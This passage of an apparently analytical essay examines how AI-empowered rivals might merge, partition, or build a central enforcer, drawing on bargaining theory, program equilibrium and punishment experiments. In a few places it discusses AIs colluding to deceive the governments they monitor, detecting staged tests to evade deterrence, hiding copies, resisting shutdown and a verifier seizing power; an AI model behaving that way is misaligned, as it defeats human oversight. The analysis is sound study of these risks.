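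In the other case, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. The contents are worth 3 to each of them, and the dollar needed for an attempt is worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each expects 2.7 from an attempt, so each tries. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and leave the safe alone. Each AI therefore expects to do better by staying separate.

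Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a shared machine should handle such differences of belief. His motivating case was two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI together. He looked for Pareto optimal policies, where no change could benefit one party without making the other worse off. He proved that under such a policy the machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and must shift priority over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

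Critch gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that they will show a green one. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27, so both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet. Critch showed that no robot that gives fixed weights to the two parties' utilities could carry it out. Under his rule, the robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the ratio becomes nine to one in her favour. After two such observations, if both parties thought them independent, it would be 81 to one.

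A country that forecast badly could lose nearly all its influence over the joint successor under terms it had gladly signed, and it would then want to break the deal if it still could. Governments would probably insist on a minimum share of influence, even though they would expect to do better without one.

Critch acknowledged several other gaps. A policy that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal, so his theorem doesn't determine which weights the parties should choose or ensure that each does better than without a deal. It assumes that they know one another's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. It also gives them no reason to report honestly, and a party might exaggerate how well it could do alone to get a larger weight.

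Merging also raises practical doubts. If an AI's goals lie inside a neural network, its builders may be unable to write them down, let alone average them with another AI's. The parties could instead train a successor on a negotiated compromise, but they would still have to check the result and make sure nobody had hidden weapons or a copy of an old system. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai adds that an AI people can shut down or alter seemingly could not merge with one they cannot. A government that insisted on keeping that control over its own AI might therefore rule out a full merger. Dai also argues that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not rely on such laws to protect them too.

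Partition avoids most of these problems. Each party keeps its own territory, resources and AIs, and an enforcer guards only the boundaries. With logarithmic values, a two-to-one partition gives A and B the same shares that a merged AI would have chosen. If their values are linear, B gets a third under partition but nothing under the merger. Nobody has to combine the parties' goals, and the enforcer's instructions can be much simpler. Merging works better when the parties care about what happens outside their own territory. If A wants to prevent torture everywhere, for example, it will not be satisfied with a partition that leaves B free to do as it likes at home. Partition might need a single supreme enforcer, but each party could guard its own boundary if defence were easy enough.

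### The starting problem

Dai noticed that merging might stop early for minds that can change their own goals but cannot build a common successor. A trusted third party could check that each group had really adopted the shared goals, but once only two large groups were left, no third party would remain to check.

Any plan for a supreme enforcer faces a similar problem, because the parties have to build it while they are still armed and distrustful. They must agree on who will build it, where, and how everyone will inspect it before any enforcer exists to hold them to that agreement. The handover is also dangerous, because if one party surrenders its weapons first, a rival can attack both that party and the unfinished enforcer.

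Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, discusses a version of this problem that he links to the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Thomas Hobbes argued that people should obey a sovereign because life without one would be intolerable. This gives people a reason to obey an existing sovereign, but it doesn't explain how people who distrust one another could create one, even if everyone would benefit. The sovereign's soldiers and police are also armed and could threaten one another. A higher authority to restrain them would have the same problem among its own members, and so on without end.

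AI might solve the problem of conflict among an enforcer's own soldiers. If the enforcer consisted of many copies of one system with the same goals, the copies would have little reason to fight each other, assuming training had really given them those goals. But the parties would still have to cooperate before the enforcer existed.

The parties might manage the handover in small steps. Each could hand over 1% of its forces at a time and stop if the other did, so neither would gain much by cheating at any step. As with the small concessions in Fearon's later model, this works only while no single step sharply raises either side's odds of winning a war. Until the handover was complete, the parties would have to enforce the agreement themselves by threatening retaliation.

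Decentralised enforcement therefore has to work for a while, at what is probably the most dangerous time. If it works then, it is unclear why the parties would replace it. Proponents can answer that an arrangement may be good enough for a year but not for ever. If mutual threats have a 1% chance of breaking down each year, they have a 99% chance of lasting one year but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. The parties might rely on threats only until the enforcer is ready. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires the parties to believe that the enforcer is less than 1% likely to fail catastrophically each year, and that they can judge this before giving up the means to correct it.

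Kavka also doubted that states were desperate enough to submit to an enforcer. A country that starts a nuclear war cannot expect to survive it, so mutual deterrence makes life among armed states more tolerable than life among armed individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. States may prefer the stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War.

### Wendt's argument for a world state

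Wendt, an international relations theorist, accepted these objections but still concluded that a world state was inevitable. By a world state he meant an organisation with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guessed that it would emerge within 100 to 200 years.

Wendt starts from the fact that states without a common authority compete to build better weapons, which makes war more destructive and so makes it more efficient to organise security on a larger scale. Because Kavka's points show that this pressure is not sufficient, Wendt added a demand for recognition. People and groups want others to accept that they have rights and a standing of their own, and he argued that they will eventually resist any order that denies them this. He described five stages, each responding to a weakness in the one before, though he allowed for setbacks and skipped stages.

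| Stage | What states accept | Why Wendt expects it to change |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No obligations; others are enemies | Conquered peoples revolt, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, though limited war remains legitimate | War grows more destructive, and citizens object to dying in it |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
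| Collective security | A duty to defend one another, by consent | A member can leave and rearm, or stop recognising others' rights |
| World state | A binding authority over organised violence | He expects no internal cause of collapse |

Only the move from collective security to a world state matters for the narrow singleton, because collective security is a form of decentralised enforcement. Wendt argued that collective security cannot last while members keep the right to secede and rearm, and that recognition is not secure while it depends on the other side's goodwill. He expected the great powers to resist longest, but to give way eventually because smaller states and groups would acquire more destructive weapons and smaller powers could federate into new rivals.

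A right to leave means that collective security could fail, but not that it will. AI that detected rearmament early would give the remaining members more time to respond, which might make decentralised enforcement more stable than Wendt supposed. His world state could also use national armies instead of its own force, and make decisions without a single leader. It would be a singleton in the narrow sense only if those armies obeyed the common authority even when it ordered them to act against their own governments.

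Immanuel Kant worried that a world state would be despotic. Wendt replied that a despotic world state would be unstable because it would deny its subjects recognition, and that sovereign states already kill foreigners without having to answer to them. He saw nationalism as part of the same struggle for recognition, and thought a world state would succeed only if it recognised nations rather than suppressing them. But his reply to Kant assumes that mistreated subjects can eventually resist. If Forethought is right that AI could let a dominant institution do without human soldiers and watch everyone with little effort, unrecognised subjects might stay dissatisfied forever without being able to change anything.

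*Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), a reply by the political scientist Vaughn Shannon, argues that Wendt both neglects human agency and relies on it. Shannon objects that talk of inevitability distracts from the conditions that could make a world state possible. This is a good objection, because Wendt's theory allows any amount of backsliding as long as progress eventually resumes. That makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory, and it is little help in predicting what would happen in the few years or decades in which powers might negotiate over AI.

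An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* entry described Wendt as something of an outlier, and reported that almost nobody in the academic debates endorsed a world government modelled on a centralised, coercive state. Most modern proponents favour gradual changes to global institutions, which might add up to a singleton in the broad sense.

### Who gains from the terms

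Wendt expected a stable world state to recognise everyone as equals. Bargaining theory predicts a less attractive outcome, in which the terms depend on each side's odds of winning a war. Suppose A would have a 60% chance of winning a war today but only 40% in ten years. A permanent split that followed those odds would give A about 60% of everything if the parties signed now and about 40% if they signed in ten years. B would have good reason to delay, and A would have good reason to threaten war unless B signed. They could agree on shares that changed with their strength, but then each would have a reason to keep competing.

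A country that could not harm the others would have nothing to bargain with, and its share would depend on whether the signatories cared about it. Wendt thought the weak would gain leverage as destructive weapons spread. But a first treaty between great powers might well be designed to stop that spread, which would remove that leverage before the great powers settled the permanent terms.

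## Game-theoretic models of agreements without a central enforcer

Rivals who will meet again can sometimes keep an agreement without an enforcer, because each can punish the other later for breaking it. Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides gain if both keep a deal but each is tempted to break it. Suppose each side gets 3 points a round if both keep the deal and 1 if both break it. If only one side breaks it, the violator gets 5 and the victim gets 0. In a single round, each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1.

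### Retaliation and decisive advantage

Now let the game continue indefinitely. Each side values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Both keep the deal until the other side breaks it, and then break it in every later round. A side that always keeps the deal gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A side that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that:

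5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping the deal is at least as good as breaking it when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. Two governments that value the next round at least half as much as this one can therefore keep the agreement without a central enforcer.

This result requires the victim to be able to retaliate. Suppose instead that a first violation has a chance q of giving the violator a decisive advantage, after which it gets 5 in every later round because nobody can punish it. Otherwise the victim retaliates as before. The violator now expects 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, in each later round, so breaking the deal is worth

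5 + δ(1 + 4q)/(1 − δ).

Keeping the deal is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ(1 − q), which gives a new threshold:

δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q).

| Chance q that a violation brings a decisive advantage | Lowest δ at which retaliation deters it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | None below 1 |

When q is 0.5, a violator gains 2 at the start and then expects 3 in each later round, the same as if it had kept the deal. It therefore does better by violating, however much it values future rounds.

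The cut-off falls if a decisive advantage is worth more. If it were worth 21 a round instead of 5, a 10% chance of getting it would make retaliation ineffective at any δ below 1. However, cautious parties, like those in the earlier square-root calculation, may not value total victory so highly.

If the parties retaliate permanently, one false alarm would end the agreement for good. They can instead retaliate for a limited time and then return to the deal, but the risk of a decisive advantage means they have to retaliate for longer to deter violations. If δ is 0.9, two rounds are enough when q is zero, but seven are needed when q is 0.25.

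Much of the dispute about decentralised enforcement is therefore about q. Early detection and retaliatory forces that could survive an attack would both lower q. A supreme enforcer might bring q close to zero for the parties, but the enforcer would be another player in the game, and nobody could punish it for breaking the deal.

Past good behaviour is weak evidence about q or a rival's intentions. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that an AI has reason to be honest while the stakes are low, even if it would cheat when they are high. As the stakes rise, it also expects fewer future dealings, because eliminating its rivals becomes possible.

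### Programs that read each other's code

Each side could retaliate without waiting for a later round if it could see in advance how the other would act. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If A binds itself to keep the deal, B still gets a payoff of 5 by breaking it, so each side's commitment has to depend on the other's.

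In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs a move, either keeping or breaking the agreement. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own program.

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) used a program that keeps the deal if the other program is an exact copy of itself and breaks it otherwise. If both sides submit this program, each gets 3. If one side submits anything else, the other side's program breaks the deal, and the side that switched gets at most 1. The game lasts only one round, so δ doesn't matter, and neither side has to survive a betrayal to punish it.

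Copy-checkers are brittle. If two countries' programmers wrote the same rule but chose different variable names, their programs would break the deal with each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which keeps the deal if it can prove that the other program will keep it too. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for proof about the other, but in fact they cooperate:

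1. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both FairBots will find it and cooperate.
2. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to statements of this self-fulfilling kind. If a standard system of arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself.
3. A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists. Each FairBot finds it and keeps the deal.

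FairBot never keeps the deal with a program that breaks it, provided that its rules of proof lead only to true conclusions. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages. But it keeps the deal with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it would gain more by breaking it. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot exploits such programs and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. It keeps a deal only if it can also prove that the other program would break the deal with a known cheat. A rival like this would exploit a country that bound itself to unconditional restraint.

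FairBot can search for a proof for ever, which no real computer can do. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that a version with a limited search still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this and many related results with software that verifies every logical step. They also settled, at least for the proof system they used, the open question of what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. The suspicious program breaks the deal unless it can prove that the other will keep it, and the trusting program keeps the deal unless it can prove that the other will break it.

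Swapping "keep" and "break" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs' searches must both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the suspicious program would keep the deal with a program that broke it, which it never does. So both searches fail, and the suspicious program breaks the deal and gets 5 while the trusting one keeps it and gets 0. When two trusting programs meet, each proves that the other will break the deal, by the same logic that lets FairBots cooperate, and both get 1. Among programs of this kind, requiring proof of compliance before keeping the deal leads to cooperation, but requiring proof of a violation before breaking it does not.

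Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. Running the other side's program is easier, but two programs that each simulate the other never finish. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided this with a program that keeps the deal outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. If the probability is 5%, two such programs produce a chain of 20 program runs on average. The last program in the chain keeps the deal and each earlier one copies it, so both sides keep the deal. Against this program, one that always breaks the deal gets a payoff of 5 in the 5% of cases where the other keeps the deal outright and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2.

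### More than two parties

Oesterheld's method fails in many games with three or more players. Each program has to simulate several others, so new simulations start faster than old ones finish. It is also harder to tell whom to punish. If A's simulation shows B breaking the agreement, B may be cheating or may be punishing C for cheating first.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. The programs use the sequence to simulate a common history of earlier rounds, in which they can see who broke the deal first. They can then sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without the shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve all of these outcomes.

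Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all behave. The first pirate can get 14 by cheating unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate cheats at random three times in four. Simulation can alert each of the others up to three times in four, but if they respond independently, they both hire a lawyer only nine times in 16. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by behaving. The other two could get a similarly poor result by trying to steal the gold themselves.

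A public source of random numbers is a much smaller institution than an enforcer, and the parties could produce the numbers jointly. But states have other problems coordinating sanctions. A coalition strong enough to punish a violator could still fail because its members acted at different times or disagreed about who had cheated first.

### Which deals commitments can support

People already use something like these programs when they hire someone to act for them. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, they settle, and neither could do better by switching to a tough one.

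Conditional commitments can be impossible to fulfill if they are circular. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to its move. For example, the flexible lawyer only has to know which lawyer the other spouse has hired.

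They prove that in any two-player game with a finite number of moves, suitable commitment devices can make any average of the possible results stable, as long as it gives each player at least as much as the other could hold it down to. Each player may still play the original game without committing to anything. Patient players can achieve the same range of outcomes through repeated play, but the devices achieve it in a single round.

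Some of these outcomes require a lottery. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, each side gets 2 if both fight. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A fair lottery over who gives way gives each side 5 on average. The devices can run it by combining random choices from both sides, so that neither side can control the result. The devices also carry out the result, which rules out the danger Powell feared, that the loser would go to war over it.

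The theorem doesn't determine which deal the parties will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, stable outcomes include 3 for each side and 1 for each side. They also include 4.33 for one side and 1 for the other, if the weaker side submits to exploitation two-thirds of the time. If two governments prepared their AIs for different deals, each AI might treat the other as a violator. The governments would have to negotiate the terms beforehand in the ordinary way.

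In Kalai and colleagues' model, players have no secrets from each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, extend the approach to players who do, with an example based on Fearon's problem of military secrets. One country doesn't know whether its rival's army is weak or strong. The rival also has a weak point in one of two places. A sneak attack on the right place would benefit the first country, but an attack on the wrong one would lose more than a successful attack would gain, so the first country won't attack without knowing where the weak point is. The rival refuses to let inspectors in to measure its army because they would discover the weak point too. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it offers too little in a settlement, and a strong rival goes to war.

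DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses secrets only to another device that has already committed to the agreed deal. If the other side submits anything else, the device keeps its secrets and switches to punishment. Secrecy matters because the punishment may work only if the violator doesn't know what it faces. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever its secret, at least its expected payoff when the others punish it. These outcomes include efficient deals that the parties could not reach if they could only disclose their secrets unconditionally.

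A conditional device would avoid the risk of leaks through an intermediary if neither side could fake the information it disclosed. DiGiovanni and Clifton treat their result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and wrote in 2022 that current systems lacked these abilities.

### What the models assume

All these results assume that the device a player submits really controls its moves. The divorce settlement would collapse if a spouse could dismiss the flexible lawyer halfway through and start fighting. The equivalent for a government would be to show its rival one AI and give another command of its forces. An AI-enforced treaty without a central enforcer would need four things:

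- Each side can read the other's AI well enough to predict its conduct, or can at least run it.
- Each side can confirm that this AI is the one in charge.
- Neither side has hidden copies, or hidden forces that the AI does not control.
- Both sides expect the same deal.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without any transparency, leaving aside randomised choices of program. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both sides break the deal. Cooperation would not be stable because a player could swap its program for a disguised cheat and get 5 while the other side carried on cooperating.

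Testing doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A government could run a copy of its rival's AI in staged situations to see whether the AI would cheat. As Duclaux and colleagues observe, such tests deter cheating only if the AI cannot distinguish them from real situations.

Transparency doesn't have to be complete, however. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated prisoner's dilemmas among eight programs that received only a partial signal of which program they faced. Each program kept the deal if it was confident enough that it faced a program it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. With signals that reflected how similarly programs behaved, the following amounts of transparency were needed for a fully cooperative equilibrium:

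| Confidence a program required | Transparency needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended up cooperating fully. But everyone in these simulations knew which eight programs were possible. A government worried about a hidden AI fears a program that is not among these eight, so more information about them would not help.

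Duclaux and colleagues worry about what their results imply for AIs that people use to check one another, where cooperation between the AIs would be collusion. Rival powers whose AIs monitored a treaty could face the same danger, since AIs that understood each other well enough to keep the deal might also be able to deceive both governments.

Short programs that search for proofs are very different from neural networks. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) brings the theory somewhat closer to neural networks. In its simplest model, each player adjusts a single number, and a higher number makes that player more likely to keep the deal. Each player's behaviour also depends on the other's number, which is weighted γ times as heavily as the player's own.

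Suppose both sides are 50% likely to keep the deal, with the payoffs used above. A player loses at a rate of 1.5 when it becomes slightly more cooperative and gains at a rate of 3.5 when its rival does. Raising its own number has both effects, but the second is multiplied by γ. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is more than 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, and away from it if γ is less.

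This threshold gives only the initial direction of learning, and the model assumes full access to the other player's numbers. Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that started above the threshold reached good outcomes, but those that started with no responsiveness did not reliably learn to respond. Someone may have to build conditional cooperation into AI systems before those systems start competing.

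### Which assumptions AI could meet

Leskelä surveys how AI systems might make their commitments believable, and finds a potentially serious weakness in every approach.

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | AIs inspect each other's internal workings | Learned systems may be as hard to interpret as brains |
| Central arbitrator | A much more capable system checks whether commitments are sincere | Running it may cost more than the deals are worth |
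| Trust networks | A and C cannot check each other, but both can check B | Depends on which AIs happen to share a design or history |
| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism responds to fixed triggers | Handles only crude commitments and can misfire |
| Delegation | A party appoints an agent with different incentives | Others must be able to check the agent |
| Repeated dealings | A cheat loses future deals | Fails once a cheat can eliminate its rivals |

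Agreeing on the deal is probably the easiest condition to meet, since diplomats or AI negotiators could write down the terms and test their systems against each other. Reading the other side's AI is harder. Leskelä suggests that this might get easier with time, because advanced AIs could redesign themselves to be more transparent if that brought them better deals. Early systems might be very capable but poor at making commitments, in which case rivals would get reliable commitments only after the period of rapid change when they needed them most.

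Better AI design alone cannot rule out hidden copies. Leskelä notes that even a perfectly transparent AI might have changed something in its surroundings before it became transparent. Rivals would have to search for data centres, weapons and anything else that could operate outside the agreed system. They could divide this work, but if they did it badly, the equilibrium would collapse in the way Duclaux and colleagues describe.

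The central arbitrator is the approach closest to a singleton. Leskelä's version only verifies commitments and leaves punishment to others, so it would not be a singleton in the narrow sense. The rivals would build it together and watch one another to make sure nobody biased it. But it would have to stay far more capable than any of them as their capabilities grew. Such a system might be able to seize hard power even if its builders had given it none. Several weaker checkers would be safer in this respect, although they might miss more.

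### Threats

A device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose A submits a program that offers B a lottery in which both keep the deal 40% of the time, and B keeps it while A breaks it the other 60%. If B refuses, A's program always breaks the deal. B's expected payoff is 1.2 from accepting and at most 1 from refusing, so B accepts, and A's average payoff is 4.2.

B could respond in kind, but if both sides submit such greedy programs, each receives 1. Two parties that can commit perfectly could therefore end up with no deal. B could also commit in advance to refuse anything worse than an equal split, and A would then do best to offer one. Commitment helps both the extortionist and the victim, and the result depends on who commits first and what each expects of the other.

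Leskelä argues that promises have an advantage over threats because the other side usually has to help verify a complex commitment. Trading partners will gladly help, but the target of a threat has strong reason to refuse. She notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. An arbitrator could similarly refuse to certify threats, and the parties would have good reason to build it to do so.

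Simple automatic devices cannot represent a complicated trade agreement, but they suit destructive threats, whose terms can be very simple. Leskelä's example is a nuclear control system, presumably built in the Soviet Union, that sensor readings alone could trigger. She notes that the Soviet authorities barely mentioned it to outsiders, which made it much less useful as a deterrent, and that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches. If such crude devices improve before rivals can verify complex promises, AI could make extortion easier before it makes agreements easier.

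Decentralised enforcement depends on believable threats, so banning them altogether would not solve the problem. A power that has committed to retaliating against treaty violations may use the same technology as one that has committed to attacking unless it gets better terms. Other countries may also disagree about which commitment a power has made, especially if the treaty is vague about what counts as a violation.

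## Experiments with people and AI agents on who should punish

Economists can test in a laboratory whether people would rather punish cheats themselves or pay for a central punisher. They mostly use the public goods game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma for groups. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, however much each put in.

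Suppose five players get 20 points each and can contribute any of them to a pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. Each player ends up with 40 points if everyone contributes everything, but only 20 if nobody contributes. A player gets back only 0.4 points for each point contributed, and the rest goes to the others, so each does best by holding back. Holding back corresponds to cheating on a treaty. Without punishment, people typically start by contributing about half of their points and contribute less as the game goes on.

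### Moving to a group that punishes

In 2006, the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose between a group whose members could punish one another and one whose members could not. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*).

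Participants played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, they chose one of the two groups, received 20 tokens, and decided how many to put into that group's pot, which the experimenter multiplied by 1.6. Everyone then got another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

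In the first round of the 2006 experiment, only 37% of people chose the sanctioning group. They contributed more than the others but earned less (39 tokens against 44), because punishment cost them more than they gained from the higher contributions. By the last round, 93% had joined. They earned an average of 51.4 tokens, while the few people outside earned 41.9. The most they could have earned was 52, so hardly anyone was still paying for punishment.

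Lo Iacono and colleagues fully reproduced the result in five of the seven cities. In Oxford, only 64% of participants were in the sanctioning group at the end, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than outsiders. More than half the participants in every city chose the sanctioning group in the first round, so the early reluctance to join did not reappear.

People will therefore often submit to enforcement voluntarily, even when they can see that it is expensive at first. But in the 2006 experiment the alternative was no enforcement, and there was no central punisher to join. About a fifth of the high contributors did the punishing. Members could also leave after any round, so the sanctioning group had to make them better off to keep them. A singleton in the narrow sense would not face that competition. On the other hand, outsiders in the experiment could not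 harm the sanctioning group, whereas a state outside a treaty might attack the states inside it.

### Paying for a police force

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) gave people a choice between punishing individually and paying for a police force. In the main part, eight groups of five could do both. Each player could put €0.50 into a pot, which the experimenter multiplied by 3.1, or stay out of the game for a safe €0.40.

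A player who punished individually paid €0.50 for each cheat they punished, and that cheat lost €1. A player who preferred the police paid €0.50 before knowing whether anyone would cheat. Every cheat then lost €1 for each player who had paid. Supporting the police therefore cost less than punishing several cheats individually, but the money was wasted if nobody cheated.

For the first ten rounds, the fines applied only to people who had contributed nothing. Players made little use of either method, although they used the police slightly more. The experimenters then extended the fines to people who contributed but did not punish, and players came to rely mainly on the police. In the last ten of the 25 rounds, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and three or more people never punished individually in the same round.

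Once most people pay for such a police force, it is very hard for anyone to stop. If the other four members of a group pay, the fifth saves €0.50 by refusing but loses €4 in fines. Yet each player would earn €1.05 a round if everyone contributed and nobody paid for the police, compared with €0.55 if everyone contributed and paid. Traulsen and colleagues report that players earned an average of about €0.51 a round when the police also fined non-payers, compared with €0.79 at best under individual punishment. They concluded that players would have gained by abandoning the police and returning to individual punishment.

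This is a small example of lock-in. The police force survived because it punished people who failed to support it, even though the players would have been better off without it. The result supports the claim that central enforcement can be stable once it exists. It is much weaker evidence that rivals would create such enforcement, because the experimenters introduced the fines on non-payers. The equivalent in a treaty would be sanctions on countries that refuse to join in sanctions, and somebody would first have to get the parties to accept those. The players also had no way to vote the police out, so each could only stop paying alone and take the fine.

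Traulsen and colleagues also made the police inefficient on purpose. They were testing a mathematical model that predicted people would choose the stable system over the more profitable one. If the stable system had also been cheap, they could not have told whether people chose it for stability or for profit. A cheaper police force might have been both stable and worth having.

### Voting on a central punisher

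Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature?*, examined how much the price matters, among other questions. They recruited 375 students at Brown University, who played the five-person game described above, with 20 points each and a doubled pot. In the main treatments, groups held up to six majority votes, each on how to deal with cheats over the next four rounds. Under informal sanctions, a player could spend one point to take four from somebody else. Under formal sanctions, a computer fined people according to rules the group chose. Some groups could have the automatic fines for free, while in others each member had to pay 5 points a round for them.

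Selfish and perfectly rational players would vote for the automatic fines in both cases. A fine of more than 0.6 points per point held back makes contributing profitable, so everyone would earn 40 points, or 35 after the fee. Under informal sanctions, the same players would not pay to punish anyone in the last round. Knowing this, they would not believe threats of punishment in earlier rounds either, so they would expect to earn only 20 points.

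In fact, the automatic fines won 75 of 87 votes when they were free and only 27 of 96 when they carried the fee. The fee deterred so many groups because informal sanctions worked much better than the theory predicts. In the second half of the experiment, people contributed over 90% of their points under either system. Groups that used informal sanctions at least twice earned an average of 31.1 points a round the first time and 36.6 the last time. The most a group could earn after paying the fee was 35.

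The fee was a quarter of the 20 points that each player could gain from full cooperation. In a parallel experiment in another country, Thomas Markussen and two of the same authors set the fee at a tenth or two-fifths of that gain, and also found that groups shifted towards informal sanctions when the fee was higher. So people seem willing to accept a central punisher that takes a small share of the gains from cooperation, but they often prefer to manage without one if the share is substantial.

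If AI made it very cheap to enforce a treaty centrally, this pattern would support the case for a single enforcer. But AI could also make it cheaper for states to watch and punish one another. Kamei and colleagues gave each system an advantage it might not have in practice. The automatic fines caught every cheat and never penalised an innocent person, and players using informal sanctions could see for free exactly what everyone had contributed. If watching others had been expensive or unreliable, more groups might have voted for the fines.

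The fee also covered only the running of the system, not the risk that the punisher would turn on the group, which is probably what governments would fear most about handing over their weapons. A country that saw even a small chance of permanent subjugation might consider its expected loss far greater than a quarter of the gains from peace.

The nearest thing to a captured punisher in these experiments was a rule that fined people for contributing. Groups could adopt it, and about 13% of individual votes favoured it, but majorities chose it only 2% of the time, always with the fine set at zero. Kamei and colleagues see this as an unappreciated benefit of majority rule, since most people do not share the destructive preferences of a few. However, all five players stood to gain equally from the pot, whereas a majority of states might well gain from turning an enforcer on the rest, for instance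 by rewriting the rules on who owns a resource.

### Where informal punishment goes wrong

When individuals can punish as they like, some punish people who contributed more than themselves, which is called antisocial punishment. In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, less than 8% of punishment went to people who had contributed more than their group's median, but the proportion varies between populations. The economist Ernst Fehr and colleagues found that antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on punishments. This is an advantage of central punishment, although a judge can decide on punishments without controlling the means of carrying them out.

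Groups can also agree on wasteful norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) found that individual punishment can support such norms as well as useful ones, in a game where it was inefficient for people to contribute. A central punisher could presumably enforce a wasteful norm too, and the experiment with police by Traulsen and colleagues suggests that this might be hard to correct.

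Retaliation is a more serious problem for states. In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis let people who had been punished punish back immediately. Players lost more money to punishment, free riders went unpunished more often, and contributions no longer rose. Kamei and colleagues also ran sessions in which players knew who had punished them but could not respond until the next round. Informal sanctions worked at least as well in those sessions as when the punishers were anonymous. Governments usually know who has imposed sanctions on them and can respond at once, so Nikiforakis's experiment may be closer to international politics.

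Agreed systems of punishment may work better than imposed ones. Kamei and colleagues compared four groups that had always voted for informal sanctions with six that had the same system assigned to them. The groups that had chosen it contributed over 6 points more per person out of 20. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance, and some of it probably arose because more cooperative people voted for informal sanctions. The result still slightly supports the idea that a negotiated treaty would hold better than the same terms imposed by a victor.

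### From students to states

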